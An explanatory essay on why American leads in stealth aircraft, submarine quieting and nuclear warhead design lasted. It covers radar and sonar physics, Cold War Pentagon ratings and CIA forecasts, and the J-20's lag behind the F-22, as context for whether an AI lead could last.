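# Why American leads in stealth aircraft, nuclear weapon design and submarine quieting lasted, and whether a lead in AI could

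## What stealth, nuclear weapon design and submarine quieting are

The United States stayed ahead of its rivals for years, and in some cases decades, in stealth aircraft, nuclear weapon design and submarine quieting. The rivals were the Soviet Union until its collapse in 1991, then Russia, which inherited most of its forces, and more recently China. Stealth aircraft and quiet submarines can be found only at short range, the aircraft by radar and the submarines by listening equipment. Nuclear weapon design here means making warheads light enough for a missile, safe in an accident and dependable after years in storage.

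Rivals had early warning in all three fields. Peter Westwick's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021) dates Soviet knowledge of the American stealth program to 1975, within a year of its first concept studies, yet no rival fielded a comparable aircraft for decades. Physicists in many countries saw in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible. In 1948, American researchers described in the open literature how a deep layer of the ocean carries low-frequency sound over very long distances, which is the physics behind hunting submarines by sound. Even so, the US Navy kept its edge over Soviet submarines largely intact until the mid-1980s, according to *The Third Battle* (2003), Cote's history of their Cold War contest.

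Writers on military AI now use these cases for comparison. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) contrasts the old American leads in stealth and precision weapons with AI and drones, where it predicts no such advantage. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an Army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute in March 2026, argues that rivals once needed years or decades to replicate an advance, but need months or weeks in AI. Whether the comparison is useful depends on why the older leads lasted.

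The most obvious reason the American leads lasted may be secrecy, along with tacit knowledge, the skill that welders, machinists and designers acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. The US government was also the only buyer and kept a specialized industry in work, and the United States held test data that nobody else could gather. Or perhaps rivals could have caught up sooner but chose to spend their money on something else.

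### Radar cross-section and the fourth-root rule

A radar sends out radio waves and detects their echo. The strength of the echo depends on the target's radar cross-section, which is the size, in square meters, of an idealized reflector that would return as much radar energy as the target does. The cross-section is distinct from the target's physical size. According to IEEE's *Radar cross section*, it varies with the target's shape and surface materials, the radar's frequency and the angle between the radar and the target. The same aircraft may therefore be very hard to detect from the front but much easier from the side, or easier to detect with a low-frequency radar than with the higher-frequency kind that guides missiles.

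The link between cross-section and detection range is the most important piece of arithmetic in the subject, and the U.S. Air Force Academy's *The Radar Range Equation*, a course text, derives it in a few steps. The radar's energy spreads out over a sphere as it travels, so the power crossing each square meter falls with the square of the distance. The aircraft scatters a share of that power in proportion to its cross-section, σ. The echo then spreads over a second sphere on the way home and weakens by the square of the distance again. The power that gets back to the radar is thus proportional to σ divided by the fourth power of the range. A radar needs some minimum echo before it can declare a detection, and solving for the range at which the echo just reaches that minimum gives

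maximum range = K × σ^(1/4)

where K bundles together everything that belongs to the radar: its power, its antennas, its wavelength and the sensitivity of its receiver.

Detection range falls slowly as a target's radar cross section shrinks, because range varies with the fourth root of the cross section. The Academy's example is a radar that detects a target of 1 square meter at 472 kilometers. For smaller cross sections, the same rule gives the following ranges.

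| Radar cross-section | Reduction | Detection range | Range lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m² | none | 472 km | none |
| 0.1 m² | 10-fold | 265 km | 44% |
| 0.0625 m² | 16-fold | 236 km | 50% |
| 0.001 m² | 1,000-fold | 84 km | 82% |
| 0.0001 m² | 10,000-fold | 47 km | 90% |

Cutting an aircraft's radar echo by nine-tenths reduces the range at which a radar can detect it by less than half. If the aircraft flew straight at this radar at 900 kilometers an hour, the defender would still have almost 18 minutes of warning, down from 31. A 10,000-fold reduction would leave about three minutes. Westwick recounts that when the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, began the stealth program in 1974, they wanted to cut the range of Soviet radars by a factor of ten, which meant cutting the aircraft's radar cross-section by a factor of 10,000.

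Shorter radar range reduces an air defense's coverage as well as its warning time. The area a radar covers is proportional to the square of its range, so a tenfold cut in range leaves it covering a hundredth of the area, and gaps that aircraft can fly through open between stations whose coverage used to overlap. Late detection also delays everything that follows. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Radar Game* divides air defense into detection, engagement and kill, each impossible without the stage before, so an aircraft detected late may be gone before anyone can aim at it. Defenders cannot easily restore the lost range with a stronger transmitter, because range also varies with the fourth root of the radar's power, and doubling it that way takes 16 times as much power.

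Most of the reduction in an aircraft's radar return comes from its shape. Flat or smoothly curved surfaces, angled correctly, reflect the radar's energy in directions where there is no receiver, and coatings absorb some of the rest. Westwick ranks materials well below shape in importance. Designers had to calculate how a whole aircraft would scatter radar waves, which required computers and diffraction theory. The resulting shapes tended to be unstable in the air, so the aircraft also needed computers to fly.

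Outsiders can only guess how small the radar cross-sections of real stealth aircraft are. Westwick notes that published estimates for the B-2 bomber ranged from 5 square meters down to 0.000001. By the fourth-root rule, a radar could detect an aircraft with the largest estimated cross-section, an ordinary target, from about 47 times as far away as one with the smallest, which it would hardly ever detect.

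### Submarine noise and passive sonar

Navies search for submerged submarines with sound because nothing else carries far enough through seawater to be practical. Radar is nearly useless. Light reaches only tens of meters, according to a naval weapons textbook hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, and even very-low-frequency radio penetrates only about ten meters. A steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance fades out within several hundred meters. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but the pulse also reveals the sender. Passive sonar only listens, and submarines defend against it by quieting, which means reducing the noise they put into the water.

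The noise has three main sources. The first is machinery. Pumps, generators and gears vibrate, and the vibration travels through their mountings into the hull and then into the sea. Cote explains that this was a particular problem for nuclear submarines, because their reactor coolant pumps ran whenever the reactor was supplying power, and most early boats also needed reduction gears between the fast turbine and the slow propeller shaft. A diesel-electric submarine running on its battery has none of this machinery running.

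Propellers add a beat at the rate at which the blades pass. If they turn fast enough, they also cavitate, meaning the pressure behind the blades drops so low that the water forms bubbles, which collapse noisily. Cavitation starts at lower speeds near the surface, where the surrounding pressure is lower. Water rushing over the hull also makes noise, but according to the naval blogger George Papangelopoulos (2018), it adds significantly to what a submarine radiates only at high speed. So when a submarine moves slowly at depth, most of the remaining noise comes from its machinery, and that is mainly what a quieting program has to reduce.

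Engineers state these noise levels in decibels, which express a ratio on a logarithmic scale. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in acoustic power, so 20 decibels is a factor of 100 and 30 a factor of 1,000. *Introduction to Decibels*, from the underwater sound education site DOSITS, warns that the ratio uses different reference levels in water and air, so a figure for a submarine cannot be compared directly with one for a jet engine. UNOLS, a group of American oceanographic institutions, sets out the usual convention for ships, which is to measure the noise from far away and calculate what the level would be one meter from the source if all the noise came from a single point.

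Decibels are logarithmic, so doubling the power of a sound adds only 3 decibels, and two 30-decibel sources together make 33. If a submarine has ten equally loud machines, silencing nine of them completely lowers the total by only 10 decibels, and any further reduction has to come from the tenth. To achieve a reduction of 30 decibels, shipbuilders must find and treat every significant source, including those that louder ones had masked.

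A given decibel reduction shortens detection range more for a submarine than for an aircraft, because the submarine's noise travels only one way, to the listener, while a radar signal must travel out and back. Where sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so cutting the range at which a given listener hears a submarine by a factor of ten takes a 100-fold cut in noise, or 20 decibels. The same cut in range for an aircraft takes a 10,000-fold cut in how strongly it reflects radar, or 40 decibels. In the deep sound channel, the layer where sound travels slowest and bends back toward the middle instead of escaping, intensity falls only in proportion to distance. Noise carries much farther there, but 10 decibels would be enough for the tenfold cut in range. The real ocean is more complicated than either case because it also absorbs sound, has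 temperature layers that cast acoustic shadows, and has zones about 50 kilometers apart where sound returns to the surface and concentrates.

How easily a submarine is detected also depends on how its noise is spread across frequencies. Cavitation and flow produce broadband noise, a hiss over many frequencies that resembles the background noise of the sea. A pump turning at constant speed produces a steady tone at one frequency. Cote describes how sonar detects such a tone by splitting the incoming sound into many narrow bands and averaging each over time. In a band that holds only background noise, the random fluctuations average out to some level x. In a band that also holds a tone of strength y, the average is x + y, and the sonar can detect the tone if y is large enough to distinguish x + y from x.

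Narrow-band analysis makes a submarine's tone easier to detect by separating it from most of the background noise. If noise spread evenly over 1,000 hertz is divided into slices 1 hertz wide, each slice holds a thousandth of the noise, while the tone keeps all its strength in one slice. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 30 decibels. The US Navy used the method in SOSUS, its network of seabed listening arrays, some of them 1,000 feet long because low frequencies need large receivers. In early experiments, by Cote's account, the arrays picked up the broadband noise of surface ships at about 100 miles. With narrow-band analysis, the same arrays could, under some conditions, detect a target across an ocean basin. The pattern of tones also helps identify the target, since each type of submarine has its own acoustic signature, according to DOSITS's *How is sound used to find submarines?*

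A single badly balanced pump can therefore undo much of the work of quieting a submarine. Designers can remove a noisy component or isolate it, typically by mounting the machinery on a raft, a flexible platform inside the hull that keeps most of the vibration from reaching the water. Rafts take up space, which makes the submarine larger, more expensive and somewhat slower. Pipes that bring in seawater at great pressure must also flex, which Cote calls a fiendish engineering problem. A quieter submarine is harder to detect, and its sonar works better because its own noise interferes less. When two submarines meet, the quieter one will probably detect the other first.

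### The difference between a bomb and a refined warhead

A country has the bomb once it can set off a nuclear explosion, which is hard to do. Dotterrer points out that students have long been able to learn the physics of fission from textbooks, but that by his count only nine countries have managed to make a bomb. He attributes this to the difficulty of getting enriched uranium and precision manufacturing equipment. Westwick also treats building a bomb, more than understanding it, as the barrier. But a country that builds one may barely be able to use it. The bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki weighed more than four tons and needed a heavy bomber to carry it. In 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the CIA noted an unconfirmed report, which Cote cites, that the only atomic bomb the Soviets had managed to produce would have to travel to its target by submarine.

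Lower weight was the most visible of the refinements that followed. A missile can lift only so much, so a lighter warhead lets it fly farther or carry more warheads. Smaller weapons could also be used in ways that a four-ton bomb could not. In 1950 Project Hartwell, a study for the US Navy, called for nuclear weapons small enough for carrier aircraft to use against submarine bases. The Navy later had nuclear torpedoes, rocket-propelled nuclear depth charges and the submarine-launched Polaris missile.

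Safety means that a warhead will not produce a nuclear explosion in a fire, a plane crash or a fall from a loading crane, and that nobody can set it off without authority. Reliability means that it will explode with about the expected force, even after decades in storage and a violent ride on a missile. A military can check its rifles by firing a sample every year, but it has to trust thousands of warheads that it will never fire, based on what their designers learned from similar ones.

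The three demands also conflict. Safety features add weight, and a design trimmed to save weight has less margin for parts that age or have small manufacturing flaws. Knowing how far to trim is the expert part of the job, and for most of the nuclear age designers learned this by exploding test devices.

All this makes a lead in warhead design harder to measure than a lead in the other two. Analysts can compare aircraft by detection range and submarines by decibels. The nearest equivalent for warheads is explosive yield for a given weight, which outsiders can estimate roughly from seismic records of tests and the size of the missiles that carry them. But this measures only how light a warhead is for its yield. Two warheads with the same yield and weight may differ greatly in how they would behave in a fire or after thirty years in a bunker, and a foreign analyst has very little evidence for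 telling them apart.

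## How a technological lead is defined and how the Soviet lag was estimated

A technological lead is a period in which one country fields a military capability that its rivals cannot match in kind or performance. People usually mean something narrower by the term. A monopoly lasts as long as rivals have no version of the capability. The fielding lag is the number of years between the leader's first operational unit and a rival's first comparable one. In a qualitative lead, the rival has the capability but it performs worse by some stated measure, such as range or noise. Advantage in combat is what the capability adds to the leader's results when the two sides fight, and it also depends on numbers, training, tactics and where the war takes place.

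Suppose country A puts a missile with a range of 200 kilometers into service in year 0. Country B fields a 100-kilometer missile in year 6 and a 200-kilometer one in year 15. A had a monopoly for six years. The fielding lag was 15 years if a "comparable" missile must have the same range, but six if any working missile counts. From year 6 to year 15, A had a qualitative lead of two to one in range, and if it had fielded a 300-kilometer missile by then, it still led in year 15. But if the two countries went to war in year 10 on an island where every target was within 80 kilometers, A's longer range would give it no advantage.

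The United States did not win its 2026 war against Iran despite a large lead. US forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days, according to Foreign Affairs, and were stronger than Iran by every metric. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft, and kept its hold on the Strait of Hormuz as of June. The United States might have done much worse without its lead in the air, so the war is poor evidence that the lead was useless. But nobody could have predicted the result by comparing the two sides' aircraft.

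### Leads that have not ended

If a lead is still running, its length so far is only a minimum. For example, suppose two leads ended after four and six years, and a third has lasted 20 years and continues. Leaving out the third gives an average of five years. Counting it as 20 gives an average of ten, which is too low by an unknown amount because the third lead hasn't ended. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They record those patients as having survived at least that long, and estimate the share of patients who survive each further year. This method works with hundreds of patients, but three military technologies are too few for it.

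People who judge a lead while it lasts have little evidence to go on. Two participants in a 1988 panel discussion, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red vs. Blue* (1988), made claims about the American lead that they could not have checked at the time. G. Kent Bankus, a Senate staff member, said that the Soviets tended to field the same technology as the Americans "about ten years behind", and he hoped that secrecy had widened the gap in stealth. John Welch, the Air Force's head of acquisition, called the stealth lead commanding and said good management could make it enduring.

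Selection bias is also a problem, since historians write about stealth and submarine quieting partly because those leads lasted, and pay less attention to leads that disappeared after two years. The political scientist Stephen Biddle found that opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 differed by under three years on average in weapon technology. Many of those armies bought their weapons from the United States, the Soviet Union or their allies, so the figure probably reflects what suppliers would sell as much as how fast anyone could copy. It also covers land wars, while two of the three American leads were in aircraft and submarines. Still, as a base rate, it suggests that a lag of ten years or more is unusual.

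### The Pentagon's comparison tables

In the late 1970s and 1980s, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering sent Congress a yearly statement supporting the budget. Each statement listed the 20 "most important basic technologies" and rated each one as US superior, equal, or Soviet superior. Arrows marked the technologies in which the balance was shifting. Other tables rated the weapons the two sides had deployed.

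William Perry, who held the post from 1977 to 1981, rated the United States ahead in 12 of the 20 technologies and the Soviet Union ahead in none in *The FY 1980 Department of Defense Program for Research, Development and Acquisition* (1979). He rated the other eight equal or uncertain. The American leads included computers, integrated circuits and underwater acoustics.

Perry (1980), in *The FY 1981 Department of Defense Program for Research, Development and Acquisition*, again found no Soviet lead in any of the 20 basic technologies, but he rated the Soviets ahead in some deployed weapons. Of seven kinds of strategic system (long-range nuclear forces and the defenses against them), he rated the Soviets ahead in three, the Americans ahead in three and the two sides equal in one. Of six kinds of land weapon, the Soviets led in two, NATO led in two, and two were equal. Perry considered the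 Soviet T-72 tank superior to the American M60A3. The United States had a clear advantage in tactical aircraft and anti-submarine warfare.

The pattern continued under Perry's successors. The Department of Defense (1985) rated the two sides' deployed technology roughly equal in strategic and land forces, with the United States ahead in the air, at sea, and in communications and intelligence. A year later, The Christian Science Monitor's *East-West 'battle of the drawing boards'* reported that the Pentagon rated the United States ahead in 14 of the 20 basic technologies and equal in the other six. By then the Soviets were approaching parity in several deployed systems, including attack submarines and fighters.

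A country can lead in the laboratory and have only parity in the field, because armies use old equipment. Perry explained in 1980 that the United States had developed most of its deployed ground weapons in the 1950s and begun producing them in the 1960s, while the Soviets had built most of theirs in the 1970s. *The Department of Defense Statement on Technology and Military Manpower* (Perry 1980) put the American lead at five to ten years in many basic technologies, such as microelectronics and jet engines. Suppose the Soviet lag was seven years. A Soviet vehicle whose design was completed in 1968 would contain technology that the Americans had in 1961. It would therefore be three years ahead of an American vehicle whose design was completed in 1958.

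Slow development made this worse. Perry told Congress in 1979 that American weapons of the 1970s took more than seven years to go from full-scale development to first operational use, and that their technology was often over ten years old by then. The Department of Defense estimated that both countries took about 8 to 15 years to develop a major system, but the Soviets kept improving a weapon after fielding it. According to CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, they froze the technology once they decided to develop a weapon, then approved follow-on improvements almost routinely. In each area they fielded a new or significantly modernized weapon every five to ten years.

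By Perry's figures, Soviet investment in weapons, research and military construction during the 1970s also exceeded the American total, by about $240 billion in 1981 dollars. Such comparisons depend on whose prices the analyst uses. Soviet defense activity in 1979 was about 50 percent larger than American when priced in dollars, and about 30 percent larger when priced in rubles.

Some of the Soviet leads in deployed weapons existed only because the United States had chosen not to compete. Perry rated the Soviets ahead in three strategic systems, two of which were surface-to-air missiles for defending the homeland and launchers for shooting down ballistic missiles. The Soviets had about 10,000 surface-to-air launchers for homeland defense and 64 launchers for shooting down ballistic missiles, while the United States had none of either.

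Perry also had to explain how the Americans stayed ahead in most basic technologies when Soviet military research was about twice the size of theirs. He thought the United States was still benefiting partly from a lead it had built in the 1960s, and that the Soviet system was good at gradual improvement but poor at innovation. He also pointed to commercial high-technology companies, which had no real Soviet equivalent. The microprocessor, which the new American guided weapons relied on, was basically a commercial development. This counts against crediting the American leads mainly to a single government buyer, at least in electronics.

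The ratings were officials' judgments, averaged over very broad fields, and they left out training, tactics and numbers. Averaging probably explains why the 1983 intelligence estimate listed Soviet leads in chemical warfare agents and some aspects of millimeter-wave radar, while the Pentagon's lists of 1979, 1980 and 1986 showed no Soviet leads. The officials also wanted money. In 1980 Perry was asking for a 13 percent real increase in research and development, and critics told The Christian Science Monitor that the Pentagon tended to sound more alarmed about the technology gap when its budget was under threat. Perry warned in both 1979 and 1980 that the American lead was narrowing, yet the number of American leads rose from 12 in 1979 to 14 in 1986. This is weak evidence against him, because the Pentagon changed the list in between, adding stealth and robotics among other things.

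The ratings give the least support to an American lead in nuclear weapon design. Nuclear warheads were not among the 12 American leads of 1979, nor among the 15 listed in the CIA's *Two Variants of Unclassified Comparison of Soviet Union and the US* (1986), which included stealth and submarine detection. An average rating for warheads could conceal an American lead in safety or in yield for a given weight. But their absence from both lists suggests that the case for a long lead in warhead design needs better evidence than general American superiority in technology.

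### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

An outsider could hardly disprove the Pentagon's tables, which described the present, but forecasts are easier to check. The best-documented forecast concerns the first Soviet atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces it through the papers of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
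|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The Soviets tested their first bomb on August 29, 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. The most probable date was nearly four years too late, and even the earliest was off by most of a year. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 date more than three weeks after the explosion, three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test. The first American test took place in July 1945, so the mid-1953 date implied a gap of eight years between the two countries' first tests, when the actual gap was four.

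The analysts' main mistake was about uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade ore, and prewar geological surveys showed little in the Soviet Union, so they assumed a shortage of ore would limit the whole Soviet program. They did not know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. They also expected export controls on equipment to slow the work.

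Better evidence was available. From late 1946, an informant at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was making very pure calcium, which the Soviets could use to produce uranium metal. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, when total American production was three to five tons a year. That was enough calcium to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the analysts' ore estimates allowed. The analysts noticed the conflict but trusted their ore estimates. In June 1947 they reported that a project on that scale was impossible with the known reserves and that the Soviet program was not going well.

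The analysts also erred by using the American bomb project as a timetable. They judged that the Soviets had at best reached the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, and counted forward from there. Steury points out that this made no allowance for espionage, published American information or captured German scientists. It also made no allowance for the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known until they tested one. A rival can skip the leader's dead ends, so the time the leader took is a poor guide to how long the rival will need.

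The analysts may also have paid too little attention. None of the about 80 estimates that the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet atomic program. American officials then made a similar mistake with the hydrogen bomb, again thinking their lead was safer than it was. The timing of the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, came as another shock, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

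### Forecasts of Soviet submarine quieting

There is less evidence on submarines. CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, Through the Mid-1990s* (1986), a National Intelligence Estimate (a joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies), predicted that quieter missile submarines would help Soviet nuclear forces survive an attack. The predicted direction was right, but the agencies completed the estimate in April 1986, and Cote dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s. The analysts were therefore projecting a change that had already begun, which is much easier than predicting one before it starts.

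Public statements from a few years earlier hint at what officials expected. When Perry listed the main Soviet weapons developments of recent years in February 1980, he included high-speed submarines but not quiet ones, and he said that Soviet forces for hunting submarines were improving only slowly. If the intelligence agencies shared this view, they underestimated how soon Soviet submarines would become quiet, an error in the same direction as the one about the bomb. But Perry's statements are weak evidence of the agencies' view, because he was speaking in public and would have had good reason to leave out anything that revealed how well the US Navy could hear Soviet submarines.

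## How long the American lead in stealth aircraft lasted

How long the lead lasted depends on what a rival had to field to end it. The lead lasted about 34 years if any stealth aircraft counts, and about 12 years if the rival needed a stealth fighter built for air combat, like the American one. The lead in stealth bombers has not ended.

### From Have Blue to the J-20

The stealth program began in 1974, and Lockheed flew a small prototype, Have Blue, in December 1977, 20 months after winning the contract. The production aircraft, the F-117, was a subsonic attack aircraft with no radar. It took 31 months from contract to first flight, and the Air Force had an operational unit in October 1983. F-117s flew over Baghdad on the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, and according to Westwick, Iraq shot down none of them during the war.

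Later aircraft took much longer. Northrop won the B-2 competition in 1981, but the bomber first flew in 1989 and entered service in 1997, according to *H-20 China's First Stealth Bomber* (Hollings, 2022). The F-22, the first stealth aircraft built mainly to fight other aircraft, became operational in December 2005. The F-35, a smaller fighter for both air combat and ground attack, followed in 2015.

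American officials expected China to take longer than it did to build a stealth fighter. In July 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who had decided to end F-22 production, said in a speech in Chicago that China was projected to have no fifth-generation fighters by 2020. (A fifth-generation fighter combines stealth, supersonic cruising and closely integrated electronics.) China first flew its J-20 stealth fighter in public in January 2011. Three days earlier Gates had told reporters that the Chinese might be further ahead than US intelligence had predicted, according to Government Executive's *As China Shows Off J-20 Stealth Fighter, A Bit of Context* (2016).

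The usual date for the entry into service of China's J-20 is 2017. China officially announced it that September, but the aircraft may not yet have been ready for combat, according to *Does China's J-20 Rival Other Stealth Fighters?*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS. Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, dates it to late 2016. Russia received its first production Su-57 at the end of 2020. China's second stealth fighter, the J-35, was almost certainly still in low-rate production in late 2025, according to *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a January 2026 study by the British defense think tank RUSI.

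| Comparison | American aircraft | Rival aircraft | Fielding lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any stealth combat aircraft | F-117, 1983 | J-20, 2017 | 34 years |
| Air-superiority fighter, China | F-22, 2005 | J-20, 2017 | 12 years |
| Air-superiority fighter, Russia | F-22, 2005 | Su-57, 2020 | 15 years |
| Smaller multirole fighter | F-35, 2015 | J-35, about 2025 | about 10 years |
| Long-range bomber | B-2, 1997 | none | 29 years so far |

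For 34 years, until China's J-20 entered service, only the United States had operational stealth aircraft. China never fielded a stealthy attack aircraft like the F-117 and went straight to a supersonic fighter, which is harder to build. The 34-year gap is therefore very weak evidence of how long China would have needed to copy the F-117 if it had tried.

The 12-year figure has a different problem because it depends on how fast the Americans moved. If the leader is slow to field its own aircraft, the fielding lag looks shorter even when the rival hasn't improved. The F-22's prototype flew in September 1990, and the Air Force then took 15 years to get the aircraft into service. Measured from first flight to first flight, the J-20 was 20 years behind.

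The date when China first had a comparable aircraft is also uncertain. RUSI describes the roughly 50 J-20s that China had in 2020 as relatively immature, and calls only the upgraded J-20A and two-seat J-20S of 2025 "mature". If "comparable" means mature, the lag behind the F-22 was closer to 20 years than 12.

### The bomber lead is still running

China has worked on a stealth bomber, the H-20, since the early 2000s. General Stephen Davis, who commands the US Air Force's bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, called China "a regional bomber force at best" in an interview for *China "Just Not There Yet" On H-20 Stealth Bomber* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). China's current bombers are versions of the H-6, which derives from a 1950s Soviet design.

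Davis was talking about a rival to the force he commands, so his opinion needs support from elsewhere, and there is some. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military said the H-20 might appear in the 2030s, and the December 2025 edition did not mention it. Official Chinese hints that the bomber was coming soon were frequent in the late 2010s but have mostly stopped. *China's J-20A stealth fighter to make first airshow performance* (Li, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, named the air force's aircraft for the flying display at the December 2026 Zhuhai airshow, and the H-20 was not among them. A debut in 2030 would already put China 33 years behind the B-2, and bombers usually enter service years after their debut. However, China's most likely wars are close to home, so it may have wanted such an aircraft less than the United States did.

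Drones make it harder to say how long the American lead in stealth bombers will last. *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) reported in November that China had publicized the GJ-11's first live-fire strike. The GJ-11 is an uncrewed stealth aircraft with the same flying-wing layout as the B-2, but it is far smaller. Two much larger stealthy flying-wing drones appeared in China in 2025 and seem to be in early flight tests. If either can carry weapons over long distances, China could end the American lead without ever fielding the H-20 bomber.

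The J-36 hasn't ended the American lead either, at least for now. It is a very large, tailless, three-engine aircraft that Western analysts class as a sixth-generation fighter. Российская газета's *Доработан китайский самолет шестого поколения J-36* (2026) reported that photographs in July 2026 showed what was presumably a fifth prototype, with reworked air intakes and engine nozzles. The article added that reports of small-series production were unconfirmed. Trevithick (2026) reported in *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights* that the aircraft was still in flight testing in late September. But RUSI expects China to field such aircraft faster than Western countries field their equivalents, which would give China the lead at the start of the next generation of stealth fighters.

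### How the J-20 compares with the F-22

Nobody outside the Chinese program has published measurements of the J-20's radar cross-section, so outsiders have to model it from the aircraft's shape. CSIS cites Michael Pelosi and Carlo Kopp of the think tank Air Power Australia, who used a method called physical optics, which calculates the electric currents a radar wave would set up on each exposed patch of the surface and adds up the resulting echoes. They concluded that the J-20 met some of the goals of stealth design. The method works well for large smooth surfaces but poorly for edges and gaps, and outsiders have to guess at the coatings, so their analysis is better evidence about the J-20's general shape than about how far away a radar would detect it.

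The J-20 is probably stealthiest from the front. Early J-20s had round engine nozzles, which reflect radar toward the rear, while the F-22 has flattened ones. Later Chinese engines reportedly have sawtooth edges that redirect some of the energy. If the J-20's radar cross-section were 100 times as large from behind as from ahead, then by the fourth-root rule a radar behind it would detect it from about three times as far away as a radar in front. This would be less of a problem for a pilot attacking a tanker from the front than for one who had to fly past a string of ground radars.

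Some analysts think China deliberately accepted the J-20's weaker stealth from behind because it wanted a long-range interceptor to hunt the tankers and radar planes on which American fighters depend. The J-20 is about a meter and a half longer than the F-22 and, by CSIS's figures, carries nearly 50 percent more internal fuel, which suits that role. If these analysts are right, it is a mistake to judge the J-20 as a failed copy of the F-22. Other analysts think it is a strike aircraft, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

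The J-20 has lagged most clearly in its engines. The first aircraft flew with Russian AL-31 engines, and China later switched to its own WS-10. China wants to equip the J-20 with the WS-15, which should let it cruise at supersonic speed without afterburners. The F-22 has had an engine that can do this since 2005. In March 2017 a Chinese engine official said that the J-20 would soon have next-generation engines. Yet the J-20As that rehearsed for the Zhuhai show on December 4, 2026 still had WS-10s, according to Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*. He suggests that the WS-15 may have problems or that the newer WS-10s may be good enough. The best WS-10s reportedly produce 32,000 to 35,000 pounds of thrust, against a target of 40,000 for the WS-15. It is unclear how many operational J-20s have the WS-15, if any do.

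China has far more J-20s than the United States has F-22s. The United States planned to build 750 F-22s but built only 187 for service. It has 185 left, of which 143 are assigned to combat units. RUSI estimates that China had around 300 J-20s in service by mid-2025 and was building about 120 a year by the end of that year. Andreas Rupprecht, a longtime observer of Chinese military aviation whom Newdick consulted, thinks China had delivered about 500 by mid-2026. That looks a little high, since 300 plus a year's production is about 420, but China may also have delivered aircraft that were built earlier and waiting for units.

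The United States also flies the F-35. Lockheed had built 1,000 of them for the United States and its allies by early 2024, but they are spread around the world. Brigadier General Doug Wickert of the US Air Force predicted in early 2025 that by 2027 China would have five fifth-generation fighters for every three the United States had stationed in the western Pacific.

The F-22 could be stealthier than the J-20 and still have lost much of its advantage in combat, because missiles can matter as much as the aircraft that fire them. RUSI judges that two Chinese air-to-air missiles in frontline service, the PL-15 and PL-17, outrange their American equivalents. They are also fast enough that if a Chinese and a Western fighter fired at each other simultaneously, the Chinese missile would probably arrive first. RUSI concludes that the traditional Western edge in the air is "no longer guaranteed"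 in the Indo-Pacific, though it does not claim that the J-20 equals the F-22.

### Russia's Su-57 and China's J-35

Russia has had much less success. The Su-57 has round nozzles like the early J-20's, and in 2018 India pulled out of a plan to develop a version of the aircraft jointly with Russia. RUSI describes deliveries since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as modest. The war has provided little evidence about the aircraft's stealth, because Russia has not sent crewed aircraft deep into Ukrainian-defended airspace on any serious scale since March 2022. Russia may be holding back a scarce aircraft, or it may doubt that the Su-57 would survive.

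Russia inherited the Soviet aircraft industry, but it fielded a stealth fighter after China did, and in far smaller numbers. RUSI's earlier study, from 2020, found that China was building a clear technical lead over Russia in most aspects of combat aircraft, as FlightGlobal reported. Justin Bronk, who wrote that study, also thinks it very unlikely that Russia could turn the Su-57 into a viable sixth-generation jet, according to RUSI's *Russia Is Trying to Make Its Disappointing Su-57 a Six-Gen Fighter* (2026).

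There is less evidence about the J-35. RUSI expects it to use electronics and weapons from the J-20, and expects production to rise quickly, as it did for earlier Chinese fighters. *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), an opinion article in Asia Times, objects that neither Russia nor China has proved its aircraft are stealthy at all. That is fair based on the public evidence, but it would be surprising if China had built hundreds of J-20s without checking the design on a radar test range. Chinese state media reported such tests in 2018.

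### Gilli and Gilli on why China had not caught up

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) offers the best-known explanation for the fighter lag. It argues that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Many scholars had assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy the leader's research without paying for it. But as the number of parts grows, the number of ways they can interfere with each other grows much faster. Ten components can form 45 pairs, while 1,000 can form almost 500,000. A stolen drawing may show where each part goes without showing which interactions caused trouble or how the engineers fixed them, so the imitator needs its own laboratories, test facilities and experienced engineers.

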